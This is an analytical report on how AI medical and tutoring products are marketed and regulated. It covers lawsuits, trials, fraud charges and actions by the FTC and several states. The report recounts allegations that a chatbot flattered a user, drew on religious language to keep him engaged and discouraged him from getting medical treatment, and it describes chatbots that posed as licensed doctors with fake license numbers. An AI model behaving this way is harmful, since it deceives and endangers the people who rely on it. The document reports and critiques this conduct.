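On July 22, 2026, Scott Winters, a former pastor from Florida, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a California state court. He alleges that GPT-4o, a model OpenAI has since retired, discouraged him from getting treatment. According to the Reuters report in ARY News' *ChatGPT advice kept man from seeking medical treatment* (2026), Winters says he asked the chatbot about repeated dizzy spells in 2025 and it advised him to stay home and limit his movement. When he asked about tenderness in his groin, it allegedly told him this was probably nothing dangerous.

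The next day he went into hospital with a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs, which he says nearly killed him. According to the suit, his doctors thought lack of movement had probably caused it. The suit also alleges that the chatbot at first advised him to consult a professional but later stopped, and that after his hospital stay it urged him to avoid the rehabilitation program his doctors had recommended.

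These are Winters's allegations, not a court's findings. OpenAI's spokesperson said that ChatGPT is not a doctor and that people should never use it as a substitute for medical care. The spokesperson added that treating chatbots as "the whole story" behind a medical outcome oversimplifies the problem and could keep people from useful tools.

Winters' allegations, as reported in CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims*, concern what the chatbot wrote, not an advertisement he had seen. He used it before OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, so that product's marketing cannot have influenced him. His suit does ask the court to pause the rollout of ChatGPT Health until outsiders have audited its safety. It also accuses OpenAI of practicing medicine without a license and of putting engagement and profit ahead of safety.

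If Winters is right, his conversations with the chatbot may have built the trust that advertising would otherwise have to build. He says the chatbot used the language of Christian ministry to keep him engaged, with lines such as "Even this is under God's watch". OpenAI has acknowledged that an April 2025 update made GPT-4o too flattering and agreeable, and withdrew it. A chatbot that agrees with its users can gain their trust over months, even if the company markets it modestly.

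In October 2026, CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* reported a suit by David Rosenthal, a 39-year-old from Washington. He alleges that ChatGPT helped him choose medications, gave him dosing instructions and reassured him when he ignored his doctor. He went into hospital with mental health problems soon after he began consulting it. That timing fits his claim, but people whose mental health is already getting worse may also be more likely to turn to a chatbot. In another suit, filed in May, parents allege that ChatGPT coached their son to take a dangerous combination of substances before he died of an accidental overdose. OpenAI called that situation heartbreaking and said it was working to improve ChatGPT's safety.

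Case reports could be more neutral than lawsuits, but they can include only what doctors find out. The doctors who treated the man with bromide poisoning learned of his ChatGPT use only after days of treatment, when he was lucid enough to tell them. Nothing in the account by DeVerna and colleagues suggests that marketing influenced him. A lawsuit may produce evidence that this case lacks, because a court can examine the conversation and ask the patient what they had read about the product.

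### Stem cells and prescription drugs

Unproven stem cell treatments are a clearer example of how health marketing can lead to harm. Businesses have sold them directly to patients for about two decades, without convincing evidence that they are safe or effective. Turner reports deaths, physical injuries, financial losses and delays in getting treatments that work. The sellers use what researchers call "tokens of legitimacy", which make a treatment look scientific and trustworthy. An AI doctor's match rate or list of physician advisers can have the same effect on a buyer, even when the evidence behind it is real.

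The comparison with stem cell clinics is limited in several ways. A clinic's marketing usually leads the patient to a particular treatment, which can cause an injury that doctors can examine. A chatbot more often does harm by reassuring someone who should have seen a doctor, so the injury looks like the ordinary course of the disease. Many people also use chatbots without having seen any health advertising, and much of the advice they get is good. The stem cell market is evidence that misleading medical claims can injure patients, but it can't be used to estimate how often claims about AI doctors do so.

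Prescription drug advertising is a closer comparison in one respect, because many of the products work. US rules require drug manufacturers to identify their advertisements as promotional and state the risks alongside the benefits. DeVerna and colleagues recommend equivalent disclosure for AI-generated medical content. But a drug has passed a regulator's review, and the patient needs a prescription from a clinician, who can refuse. A person using an AI doctor at home may have neither protection. A chatbot's risks are also harder to state in an advertisement than a drug's fairly stable list of side effects, because the chatbot's errors depend on the question and change with each new model.

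### People with few alternatives

An exaggerated advertisement may also lead someone to useful advice they would otherwise have gone without. In the West Health-Gallup survey, 16% of recent users turned to AI because they couldn't reach a provider and 14% because they couldn't pay for a visit. Among those in households earning less than $24,000 a year, 32% said they couldn't pay, compared with 2% in households earning $180,000 or more. In the KFF poll, 38% of users under 30 said a major reason was that they had no regular provider or couldn't get an appointment.

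Some people's only alternative to an AI doctor may be a search engine or nothing at all. An AI can explain a diagnosis to them in plain language at any hour, and explain it again if they don't understand. But these people may also get the worst advice. DeVerna and colleagues cite evidence that chatbots' answers are substantially less accurate in languages other than English, and warn that cheap AI could weaken the pressure to provide human care.

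Marketing that raises trust can help some users and harm others. As an invented example, suppose that 1,000 people consult an AI that is right for 900 of them, and that an exaggerated claim raises the share who follow its advice from 60% to 80%, whether the advice is right or wrong. Then 180 more people follow good advice and 20 more follow bad advice. The claim does more harm than good if those 20 people lose, on average, more than nine times what the 180 gain. That is unlikely if the AI's mistakes all concern colds, but quite possible if they include missed strokes. If the AI were right for 980 people, the average loss would have to be more than 49 times the average gain, so the same exaggeration becomes less dangerous as the product improves.

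A company could get most of the benefit without exaggerating. If it told people which kinds of advice its AI often gets wrong, the 180 who got good advice could still follow it, and more of the 20 who got bad advice would know to check.

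## Do "AI teacher" products show the same pattern?

Companies also sell AI as a "teacher" or "tutor", presenting it as doing a teacher's work, such as explaining a subject, setting practice and correcting answers. Calling a product a tutor claims less than calling it a doctor, because in most places a human tutor doesn't need a license.

"AI teacher" products partly show the same pattern. Some are marketed beyond the evidence, and one company's founder faces fraud charges. But researchers have run several randomized trials in which real students used an AI and then took an exam, and some found that the AI helped. There is far less evidence of that kind for AI doctors.

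### Borrowed evidence

*AI Tutoring Beats Active Learning in New Harvard Study* (Sengupta, 2026), published on the website of Bookbot, a children's education technology company, reports that Harvard students "learned more than twice as much" from an AI tutor as from one of the university's best interactive classes. The study tested a tutor that Harvard physicists had built for their own undergraduates, so it is not evidence about a product for children. Sengupta does warn that the full picture is "more nuanced than 'AI beats teachers'", but a parent who reads only the headline will miss that.

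Evidence about a seller's own product seems to be rarer. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) is an independent randomized evaluation of Medly, a platform that helps students practice for GCSEs, the exams most English pupils take at about 16. The researchers knew of no earlier randomized trial of a generative AI tutor designed to help with written answers to school science exam questions. If they are right, companies already selling such tutors had no such trial to cite.

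### AllHere and "Ed"

The boldest promises were about "Ed", a chatbot that the Boston startup AllHere built for the Los Angeles Unified School District, the second-largest in the US. Alberto Carvalho, then the district's superintendent, launched it on March 20, 2024. He presented it as a "personal assistant" that would answer families' questions in several languages and help improve grades and attendance, according to Peetz Stephens, Prothero and Vilcarino (2026), in *Lessons Learned About Bold Tech Initiatives From the LAUSD Chief's Departure*.

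A month later, Carvalho told a conference that Ed would turn a system of 540,000 students into "540,000 'schools of one'". *AllHere Set Meeting With LAUSD Leaders Months Before Landing $6.2M Chatbot Deal* (Keierleber and Moore, 2026) reports that he and AllHere's founder, Joanna Smith-Griffin, promoted Ed together at several conferences that spring. The customer was therefore doing much of the marketing. Other districts might reasonably trust a superintendent more than a salesperson, but few students had used the product Carvalho was praising.

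He had said 55,000 students in 101 schools would get Ed immediately. The district later described a small number of schools, each with a sample of students and parents. In November 2024, the Los Angeles Times reported that it was hard to find anyone who had used any part of the system since the launch (*Founder of company that created LAUSD chatbot charged with fraud*, 2024).

AllHere furloughed most of its employees on June 14, 2024, less than three months after the launch. The district soon disconnected Ed, and AllHere entered bankruptcy in September. By then, under a $6.2 million contract, the district had paid about $3 million, or roughly $55 for each of the 55,000 students. District officials say they received services and technology for the money, but Keierleber and Moore found this hard to confirm.

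In November 2024, federal prosecutors charged Smith-Griffin with securities fraud, wire fraud and aggravated identity theft. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York describes the alleged lies in *CEO Of Artificial Intelligence Startup Company Charged With Defrauding Investors*.

| | What she allegedly told investors in spring 2021 | What prosecutors say was true |
|---|---|---|
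| Revenue in 2020 | About $3.7 million | About $11,000 |
| Cash | About $2.5 million | About $494,000 |
| Customers | Included the New York City and Atlanta school systems | No contract with either |

Prosecutors say she obtained nearly $10 million from investors. She pleaded not guilty in December 2024. By April 2025, she was in talks with prosecutors to resolve the case, according to Law360's *USA v. Smith-Grffin*. The court postponed conferences three times that year to give the two sides more time. The charges were still unproven in March 2026, when Keierleber and Moore reported no activity in the file since the last postponement, on September 25, 2025.

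In a second investigation, FBI agents searched Superintendent Carvalho's home and office on February 25, 2026. *LAUSD Superintendent Carvalho Breaks Silence on FBI Raid of His Home, Office* (Blume, Winton and Mejia, 2026) reports that people who reviewed the warrant confirmed the search was related to AllHere. Carvalho denies wrongdoing. He resigned on June 21 with no charges against him and the investigation still open, according to *Carvalho Resigns as L.A. Unified Superintendent Amid Federal Investigation* (Blume, 2026).

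The school board had planned to vote on dismissing Carvalho. Dale reports in *Newly-released letters show LAUSD moved to fire Carvalho before he resigned* that the board accused him of, among other things, accepting $4,633.37 in travel and lodging from AllHere to speak at a conference. His lawyers replied that the district's earlier inquiries into AllHere had cleared him of misconduct.

The criminal charges, like Elizabeth Holmes's conviction, are about misleading investors, not users. So few people used Ed that there is little evidence on whether it could teach.

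The case is better evidence about buyers. Professional buyers are harder to mislead than patients only if they check what they are told. Los Angeles could not try the product before hiring a small company to build it, and that company had little or no experience with AI, according to Keierleber and Moore. Investors could have asked New York's school system whether it was a customer. Natalie Milman, a professor of educational technology leadership quoted by Peetz Stephens and colleagues, recommends testing any tool with a small group before giving it to a whole district.

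### Better practice, worse exams

Students can also learn less from a chatbot that works well. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes a randomized trial at a large high school in Turkey. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published the study in 2025. The trial covered about fifty ninth- to eleventh-grade classrooms and four 90-minute math sessions in fall 2023, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*.

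Some students practiced without AI, some with GPT-4 as an ordinary chatbot, and some with a tutor version that gave hints but withheld the answers. They all then took an exam without AI. The practice results below come from KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests*. The standard deviations and the sample size of 839 students come from *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), a survey of such trials.

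| Compared with students who had no AI | Practice problems solved correctly | Exam without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% more | 17% lower (−0.19 standard deviations) |
| Tutor version | 127% more | About the same (−0.01 standard deviations) |

A standard deviation measures how spread out scores are. If the scores followed a bell curve, a loss of 0.19 standard deviations would move an average student from 50th place to about 58th in a group of 100.

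A company could truthfully advertise that students solve 127% more problems with its tutor, even though these students did no better in the exam. Most parents would take the claim to mean that their child will learn more. Doctronic's 99.2% match rate similarly doesn't show whether its patients' health improved, but in the tutoring trial researchers measured the outcome too. The tutor version largely avoided the ordinary chatbot's harm, which is a benefit, but the trial doesn't support a claim that it improves learning.

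The trial used a 2023 model at one school. Restricting an AI also doesn't always help. The survey of trials describes an experiment in Berlin in which 334 university students studied extracts from an economics textbook, some with a GPT-4 tutor based on the text. Students who could use the tutor throughout scored 0.34 standard deviations higher in an exam without AI than those who had only the textbook. Students who had to read alone for ten minutes before using it scored 0.13 higher, a difference that could have been due to chance.

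Students may also be letting AI do their thinking outside experiments. FutureEd calls this "cognitive surrender" in its account of *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, a June 2026 working paper, but cautions that no single study settles how much AI harms learning.

### The Harvard physics tutor

In *AI Tutoring Outperforms Active Learning*, Kestin, Miller and colleagues (2024) tested the tutor that Bookbot's article describes. Their trial had 194 undergraduates in an introductory physics course and covered surface tension and fluid flow in consecutive weeks. Each student learned one topic from the AI tutor and the other in class, so the researchers could compare the methods without worrying that one group was better at physics.

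The classes used active learning, in which students work on problems together and the lecturer gives feedback. The AI tutor took students through the same activities, and Kestin gave it the feedback notes he planned to use in class, according to KQED. Students learned more than twice as much with the tutor, in less time. The peer-reviewed version, *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning*, appeared in *Scientific Reports* in 2025.

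This was a demanding comparison because the instructors were using a method they had refined for years. Miller said the course was already "very, very well taught" (Harvard Gazette, *Professor tailored AI tutor to physics course. Engagement doubled*, 2024). By contrast, the doctors in Microsoft's diagnostic study couldn't look anything up.

The result covers only two lessons at a very selective university. It also depended on the instructors' own materials, which a company selling one tutor to thousands of schools wouldn't have for each course. The researchers recommended using the tutor to introduce new material, so that teachers could spend class time on harder problems. Kestin told KQED that he didn't mean AI should replace professors, although a seller could easily use his paper's title to suggest that.

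### Trials from 2026

The largest of the new trials suggests that the instructors' role in the Harvard result matters. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) covered 7,200 students over three semesters. The researchers encouraged instructors to design whatever AI tools they thought would help their own classes. These tools improved results in supervised, in-person exams, where students couldn't use a chatbot. This is strong evidence for AI that teachers design and adjust themselves, but weaker evidence for a finished product that a company sells to everyone.

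*StudentBench* (2026) tested AI that had much less help from teachers. Researchers randomly assigned students preparing for the GRE, an admissions test for graduate school, to an AI tutor, a human tutor or no tutor. The AI planned the lessons, wrote the practice problems and taught the students live, using only two prompts. AI and human tutoring produced equivalent gains, defined as within 0.25 standard deviations of each other, roughly the gap between 50th and 40th place in a group of 100.

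The claim that AI tutors are as good as human ones therefore has real support for GRE preparation. A seller would still need to test its own product, because its prompts and software could make the same model a better or worse tutor. The result is also weak evidence about tutoring a ten-year-old in fractions, who may need somebody to keep them working.

### Why education is easier to check

Medical advice is a credence good, and teaching is partly one too. A parent can't easily tell how much a child would have learned without the app. In both markets, a pleasant experience can hide a poor result. A chatbot can reassure a patient who has a blood clot, and a teaching app can help a child hand in correct homework without learning the material.

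| | AI doctor | AI teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses it | Usually the patient | A school, a parent or the student |
| When a failure shows | Within hours, years later or never | Often at the next exam without AI |
| Who measures the outcome | Usually nobody | Schools, for every student who takes the exam |
| Whether people can repair the harm | Sometimes not | Usually, with more teaching |

Exams make trials much cheaper. Suppose researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a loss as large as the Turkish one, using the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. The standard formula gives 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.19², or about 430 students per group, if they assign students individually. (They need more if they assign whole classes.)

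Suppose an AI doctor doubles the share of users who get emergency care too late, from one in 1,000 to two in 1,000. At these invented rates, a trial would need about 23,500 users per group to detect the difference, because almost none of them would have an emergency. A tutoring trial can be smaller because every student's exam score provides useful data, so a company that sells an AI tutor has less excuse for not having run one.

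Exams don't automatically protect schools that buy AI teachers. A school that sees good exam results still needs a comparison group to know whether the AI caused them. A school that grades homework done with AI may not notice a problem. Exams also miss some of what teachers do, such as keeping a struggling student in school.

In Los Angeles, the district paid before there were any results to examine. On September 1, 2026, it announced that it had blocked all generative AI tools on students' laptops and tablets (Dale, 2026, *LAUSD students barred from AI use*). Experts had told Peetz Stephens and colleagues that the Ed affair could add to a backlash against technology in schools, though other worries, including screen time, were also growing. The block applies to ordinary chatbots and also to any AI tutor that has done well in a trial.

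## What do regulators and courts do about it, and does it deter?

Nobody can stop patients from consulting an AI doctor at home, so they depend on regulators and courts for protection. American authorities have treated exaggerated claims as deceptive advertising and false titles as unlicensed medical practice. Utah has waived some of its rules in return for supervision. These efforts have changed a few products, but there is little sign so far that they deter other sellers.

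### Deceptive advertising

The FTC can act against a misleading health advertisement whether or not the product is a medical device. Under Section 5 of the FTC Act, an advertisement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decision. The FTC looks at the net impression, which is what an ordinary consumer takes from the whole advertisement, including the fine print. If a company promises a diagnosis in the headline, a disclaimer at the bottom of the page usually won't undo that impression.

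A seller also needs substantiation, which means having evidence for a claim before making it. For health claims, the FTC requires "competent and reliable scientific evidence", and what counts depends on the claim. A company that says its app improves health would generally need a randomized trial. A company that says its app detects a disease would need to compare the app's answers with the results of a reliable test.

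The startup HeHealth had no such comparison for many of its images. In March 2024, it launched Calmara, an app that looked for sexually transmitted infections (STIs) in a photograph of a partner's penis. The 19th (2024) reported that users got a verdict of "Clear!" or "Hold!!!", with a disclaimer that the partner wasn't necessarily free of all STIs. Most people would probably take "Clear!" to mean that sex was safe, so the disclaimer contradicted the net impression.

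HeHealth advertised accuracy of up to 94.4% for more than ten conditions. According to the FTC (2024), the company's main study covered only four STIs and tested the AI on a fairly small number of images. Some images came from people who had never had a diagnostic test, so nobody could be sure of the correct diagnosis. Four of the study's five authors worked for HeHealth or were its paid consultants.

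The FTC was also concerned about infections with no visible signs. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 partners have an infection and only 30 of those have visible signs (these numbers are invented). An app that identifies the presence or absence of visible signs correctly 94.4% of the time would catch 28 of the 30 and correctly clear 850 of the 900 uninfected people. It would also clear 72 infected people, including the 70 with no visible signs. About 8% of the 922 people with a "Clear!" verdict would therefore have an infection, compared with 10% of all the partners.

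The FTC demanded HeHealth's evidence on June 10. HeHealth agreed to withdraw both of its STI apps and their advertising by July 15, delete customers' data, and refund any US customers who were still owed a scan and asked for their money back. It paid no fine. The FTC closed the investigation without deciding whether HeHealth had broken the law, partly because the app had few American users.

The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive advertisement, but it can seek fines if it has already sent the company a formal notice that such claims are illegal. HeHealth received one on June 11, so any later violation could cost it up to $51,744. Three fines of that size would exceed the $150,000 that NextMed agreed to pay in July 2025. That case, which did not involve AI, concerned allegations of misleading prices, unsupported weight-loss claims and fake reviews.

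Texas used its consumer protection law against an AI accuracy claim in September 2024. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sold hospitals software that summarizes patients' records, and advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. By the rule of three, supporting that figure would take about 300,000 summaries in a row without a severe hallucination. The state's attorney general alleged that the company's accuracy figures were probably wrong. Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no penalty, but agreed to explain what such figures mean and how it calculates them. Under the same terms, Doctronic would have to disclose that another AI judged its 99.2% match rate.

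### The FTC's proposal on AI accuracy

On July 1, 2026, the FTC proposed a policy statement on AI accuracy, but it mainly addresses a problem other than overclaiming. The FTC would treat a company as deceptive if it steered its model away from a correct answer without telling users, as the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit explains in *FTC Seeks Comment on AI Accuracy Policy Statement* (2026). Hallucinations alone would not count as deception, because they come from technical and resource limits, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026).

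The proposal would therefore not cover a chatbot that wrongly advised a man with a blood clot to rest at home. It might cover a company that secretly steered patients towards a sponsor's drug, although the FTC's main concern is ideological steering. The ordinary rules would still require a company to have evidence for any accuracy figure it advertised.

The FTC's reasoning could help a case against an overclaim, because the agency treats AI companies' own marketing as evidence that they have promised users the most reliable answer they can provide. But its priorities may be changing, since its earlier AI work focused largely on false claims about what products could do (Inside Privacy, *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy*, 2026). The policy statement is still a proposal. Public comments closed on July 31, and even a final version would only explain how the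 FTC reads existing law.

The proposal follows an executive order that President Trump issued in December 2025. According to Athni, the order also told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws it considers excessive. The FTC names Colorado's AI law as one that federal law may override. But neither the order nor the proposal repeals a state law, and courts would have to settle any conflict.

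States have continued to sue under their own laws. Kentucky's attorney general sued Character.AI and its founders in January 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), and Pennsylvania sued the company in May.

### Professional titles and licenses

A regulator that enforces a title law only has to show what the seller or the chatbot claimed to be, so it doesn't have to test the product.

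California's AB 489 bars AI systems from using letters such as MD or RN, and from designs that falsely imply the user is dealing with a licensed clinician. Oregon prohibits AI from using nursing titles. Tennessee bars AI from presenting itself as a licensed mental health professional and treats violations as deceptive trade practices. Texas requires disclosure when a provider uses AI in diagnosis or treatment. Athni describes all four laws as part of a patchwork. A bill in Congress would impose a similar ban on impersonating professionals.

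These title laws deal better with false credentials than with exaggerated ability. The seller of an "AI doctor" can argue that the word "AI" tells customers that no human doctor is involved. The seller could also drop the title and keep the accuracy figure. In the experiments on patients' trust, an accuracy claim had a large effect and a professional title had little or none, so these laws may restrict the less persuasive claim.

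Some states have gone further. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Colorado, Illinois, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont. The meaning of "ban" may vary by state. The Tennessee law that Athni describes restricts what an AI may claim to be, so a company might still be able to offer the same conversations under another name.

Pennsylvania sued Character.AI's parent company under a medical licensing law that predates chatbots. The Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026) says a state investigator searched the site for "psychiatry" and chose the character "Emilie". When the investigator described feeling sad, tired and unmotivated, the chatbot brought up depression and offered to book an assessment. The investigator asked whether it could assess the need for medication, and it replied that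 this was "within my remit as a Doctor". Users had interacted with the character about 45,500 times by April 17, 2026.

The state sued on May 1, seeking an injunction (a court order to stop the conduct). It doesn't have to prove that the character "Emilie" injured anyone, which is a great advantage because patients often can't tell that they have had bad advice. But this also means the court could decide the case without finding out how many users believed Emilie was a doctor, or what they did as a result.

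Character.AI displays prominent warnings that its characters' messages are fiction. Users create the characters, and the state sued only the company that runs the platform. Whether licensing law makes that company responsible for a character's claims is a new question for the courts.

The company filed for bankruptcy on October 12. Bankruptcy pauses most lawsuits, but it generally doesn't stop a government from enforcing laws that protect the public, so Pennsylvania can probably still seek its injunction. On October 14, a coalition of attorneys general, including Pennsylvania's, told the bankruptcy court what they would want from any buyer, including the removal of characters that pose as doctors, therapists or attorneys, according to Bot Mutiny. Bot Mutiny mentions Pennsylvania's suit but no ruling in it.

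An injunction against the company might not automatically bind a buyer, so the conditions of any sale could do more to remove fake doctors than the suit.

European law may leave a similar gap. The EU's AI Act requires companies to tell users they are dealing with an AI, but The Next Web argues that a character could meet this requirement and still claim to be a licensed psychiatrist. The EU's Medical Device Regulation is stricter about marketing. Article 7 bans advertising that credits a device with abilities it doesn't have or leaves out a likely risk. But it applies only if the product counts as a medical device, and a seller can try to avoid that by describing its chatbot as a source of information.

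### Utah's supervised exception

Utah allowed Doctronic to do something the state's rules would otherwise have prevented, and supervises the company in return. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) stated in the agreement that this was not an endorsement or approval of Doctronic's AI.

Utah's medical board learned about the pilot only after it had started. On April 20, 2026, 11 of the board's 14 members signed a letter calling on the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) argued that renewing a prescription is a clinical decision, because the patient may need a different dose or have a new side effect. Without a check for such changes, patients could stay on an outdated treatment for months or years.

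State officials refused the next day. In *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), they replied that a physician was approving every renewal before it reached a pharmacy. If this phase goes well, physicians will check prescriptions soon after the AI issues them, and in a third phase they will check only a random sample. In all three phases, the AI must ask about side effects, allergies and whether the drug still works, and pass complicated cases to a physician.

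That answer was good for patients in the first phase but much weaker for those in the third. The American College of Physicians objected that high agreement between the AI and the reviewing physicians alone would not show that the AI was safe to use independently.

According to Fierce Healthcare, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases in the first five months, and Doctronic's physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. The AI passed the other 28% to a physician, who considered that decision appropriate 69% of the time and overly cautious the rest. Overall, the physicians agreed with the AI in about 85% of cases (0.72 × 91 + 0.28 × 69).

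The company also gives a figure of 97%, which counts every renewal that either of two physicians found appropriate. The second physician reviewed a case only when the first wanted more information before renewing, so the second review could only raise the figure. The remaining 3% of renewals amounts to about two in every 100 requests. In the first phase, a physician can stop these before the patient gets the drug. In the third phase, most would go straight to the pharmacy unless the AI had improved.

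Those cases weren't necessarily dangerous. Doctronic rated the risk in the disagreements it reported as no more than "minor-to-moderate." About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy had received no reports of serious safety incidents. It also did not yet have robust evidence of benefits, because it had scheduled most measurements of them for later.

Supervision has improved the pilot. Slides that Utah prepared for the medical board list outside checks of Doctronic's data, clearer liability terms, stronger requirements for continuity of care and the removal of one drug. The AI office has also formed a working group with the board.

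Meanwhile, the state has let more companies take part. In March it granted Legion Health a waiver for psychiatric drug renewals, according to Axios' *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions* (2026). In October it added three pilots, for prescription refills, pelvic floor therapy plans and acne treatment. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that the acne pilot allows an AI to issue a patient's first prescription. Doctronic's AI, by contrast, can only renew what a clinician has already prescribed.

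All three new pilots could eventually operate without human review (Vaidya, 2026, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health*). Utah announced outside evaluators at the same time (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*). If the evaluators are independent, they would correct a major weakness of the early Doctronic results, which came from the company's own physicians.

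None of this supervision extends to Doctronic's advertising, which still included the 99.2% match rate seven months into the pilot.

### Do sellers change their claims?

| Case | What authorities objected to | What the seller paid | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| HeHealth, 2024 | Accuracy claims for an STI app | Refunds, no fine | The company withdrew both apps |
| Pieces, 2024 | Accuracy claims to hospitals | Nothing | The company agreed to explain its figures |
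| NextMed, 2025 | Prices, weight-loss claims and reviews | $150,000 | The company accepted limits on its marketing |
| Character.AI, 2026 | Characters posing as clinicians | Nothing so far | No ruling reported by mid-October |

None of these cases produced a ruling that an AI doctor's accuracy figure was false. They are also few compared with the number of questionable products. A 2024 search of OpenAI's GPT store found 624 health chatbots with a professional title in the name or description.

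At this rate of enforcement, a penalty like NextMed's does little to deter sellers from overclaiming. If 1,000 companies overclaimed and regulators made two of them pay $150,000 each, the expected cost would be $300 per company, the price of about eight Doctronic visits. These numbers are invented, but even if regulators caught ten times as many companies, the expected cost would be only $3,000. Losing the whole product, as HeHealth did, is a stronger deterrent for a company with little else to sell.

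The FTC can act quickly. It demanded HeHealth's evidence within three months of the launch of the company's app, Calmara, and HeHealth agreed to withdraw the app about a month later. But Calmara was an easy target, with few customers and a study that listed its own flaws. A case against a larger company with a better study and more lawyers would probably take much longer.

A month after Pennsylvania sued Character.AI, a journalist tested whether other companies had taken notice. *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI* (White, 2026) reports that chatbots on five other role-playing and companion sites gave false Pennsylvania medical license numbers. On Talkie, a character called "Dr. Jenna", with more than 37,000 "connectors", gave the number 12345. In the same test, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini did not claim to be licensed.

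This is evidence against a strong, immediate deterrent effect, but it doesn't compare the sites before and after the suit, and some may have had more fake doctors before it. Replika's chatbot at first declined to give advice, and supplied a license number only after the reporter told it to be a doctor. A person who does that is less likely to be fooled than one who finds a ready-made "Dr. Jenna". Replika also said it had "taken measures" to address valid concerns raised in the suit.

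Companies that ask a lawyer may be more cautious. Troutman Pepper Locke (2026), a law firm, advised health technology companies to treat the Pennsylvania case as a reason to reassess how they design, market and supervise their products. Changes made on such advice would be hard to see from outside, because nobody counts the advertisements a company decides not to run.

Publicity sometimes works faster than the law. The number of active advertisements mentioning MEDVi nearly halved after a reporter asked about its fake doctors, and Utah published more about Doctronic's pilot because of public attention. But reporters can investigate only a few companies and tend to choose those with the most colorful claims, so an unexplained percentage on an otherwise professional website is less likely to make the news.

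### What each remedy would reveal

Larger penalties would deter overclaims only if somebody could find them. The proposed remedies differ in what they would bring to light.

| Remedy | What it could reveal | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Proof before sale | Claims with no adequate study behind them | Rare harms and the effects of later updates |
| Independent testing | Failures the company didn't look for or publish | What patients do with the advice |
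| Public reports of harm | Rare injuries and patterns across many patients | Harm that nobody connects with the AI |
| Liability | What the company knew | Harm to people who can't or don't sue |

Requiring proof before sale would have exposed the problems with Calmara before anyone relied on a "Clear!" verdict. HeHealth already had to have evidence before launch, but it didn't have to show it to anyone until the FTC asked. However, companies often replace an AI model within months, and if every small update needed a new trial, patients might have to keep using a worse version. A regulator could instead require a trial before launch, shorter tests after each update, and another trial when the product's purpose changes.

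Independent testers can repeat the same cases whenever a company releases a new model, and they can concentrate on dangerous failures that don't show up in an average score. Mount Sinai's researchers found ChatGPT Health's errors on asthma this way within days of its launch. Testers would need permission to enter invented patients, which Doctronic's terms forbid without written consent. They would also have to keep some cases secret, or companies could tune their products to pass. Tests with members of the public would cost more but would also show whether people understood the advice.

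No practical test can find an error that occurs once in a million conversations, so regulators also need reports from real use. Pennsylvania takes complaints by form, hotline and email, according to the Shapiro Administration, but these channels are for reporting chatbots that pose as licensed professionals. A patient with a delayed diagnosis may not think of using them. Utah requires more from Legion Health, whose monthly reports must include complaints and adverse outcomes as well as the numbers of accepted and denied prescription renewals, according to TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot*.

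A public register could also mislead people. A company that called its users a week after each consultation would discover more harm than one that waited for complaints, so it would look more dangerous. To make the figures comparable, a regulator would have to set the same follow-up rules for every company and publish the number of consultations alongside the number of injuries.

Liability suits are the best way to find out what a company knew, and the only one of the four remedies that can compensate the patient. But they work slowly and depend on people realizing that the advice harmed them. Lawmakers could make them more useful by restricting the arbitration clauses and $200 limits that keep small claims out of court. Companies might then run fewer internal tests because they expected the results to appear in a lawsuit, unless the law also required testing.

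The least burdensome remedy for accuracy figures is the one Texas used with Pieces. A company that had to publish its definition of "accurate", the cases it used and who judged them could still advertise a good result. Few patients would read these details, but reporters, rival companies and regulators could check them without first going to court.

### The case against strict rules

Strict rules can also harm patients by delaying useful care. Up to 500,000 people in Utah lack adequate access to mental health care, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which argues that faster prescription renewals would prevent some of them from getting worse. A patient who runs out of an antidepressant because no doctor is available may be worse off than one whose prescription an imperfect AI renewed.

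Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that 125,000 Americans die preventably each year because they don't take their medication as prescribed, and that about 30% of the problem comes from difficulty getting the prescription. If that share applied to the deaths, difficulty getting prescriptions would account for 37,500 a year. Preventing 1% of those would save 375 lives a year, so a year's delay could lead to hundreds of deaths.

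However, Pavelle has a product to sell, and the 30% includes people who can't afford their medicine, whom an AI renewal may not help. Nobody has shown that Doctronic's service prevents deaths. The seller of any untested product could also make the same argument about delay, even if the product does more harm than good. The argument is strongest where patients have no other source of care and mistakes are easy to reverse, as with many routine renewals. It is weakest for an AI that decides whether chest pain can wait.

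Regulators can avoid much of the conflict by applying different rules to using a product and to advertising it. Doctronic could keep offering its free chat while it ran a trial, as long as it didn't advertise results it hadn't yet shown. Some people who would have benefited might never try the chat because its advertising was less impressive, but taking the chat away from the people who already use it would do much more harm.
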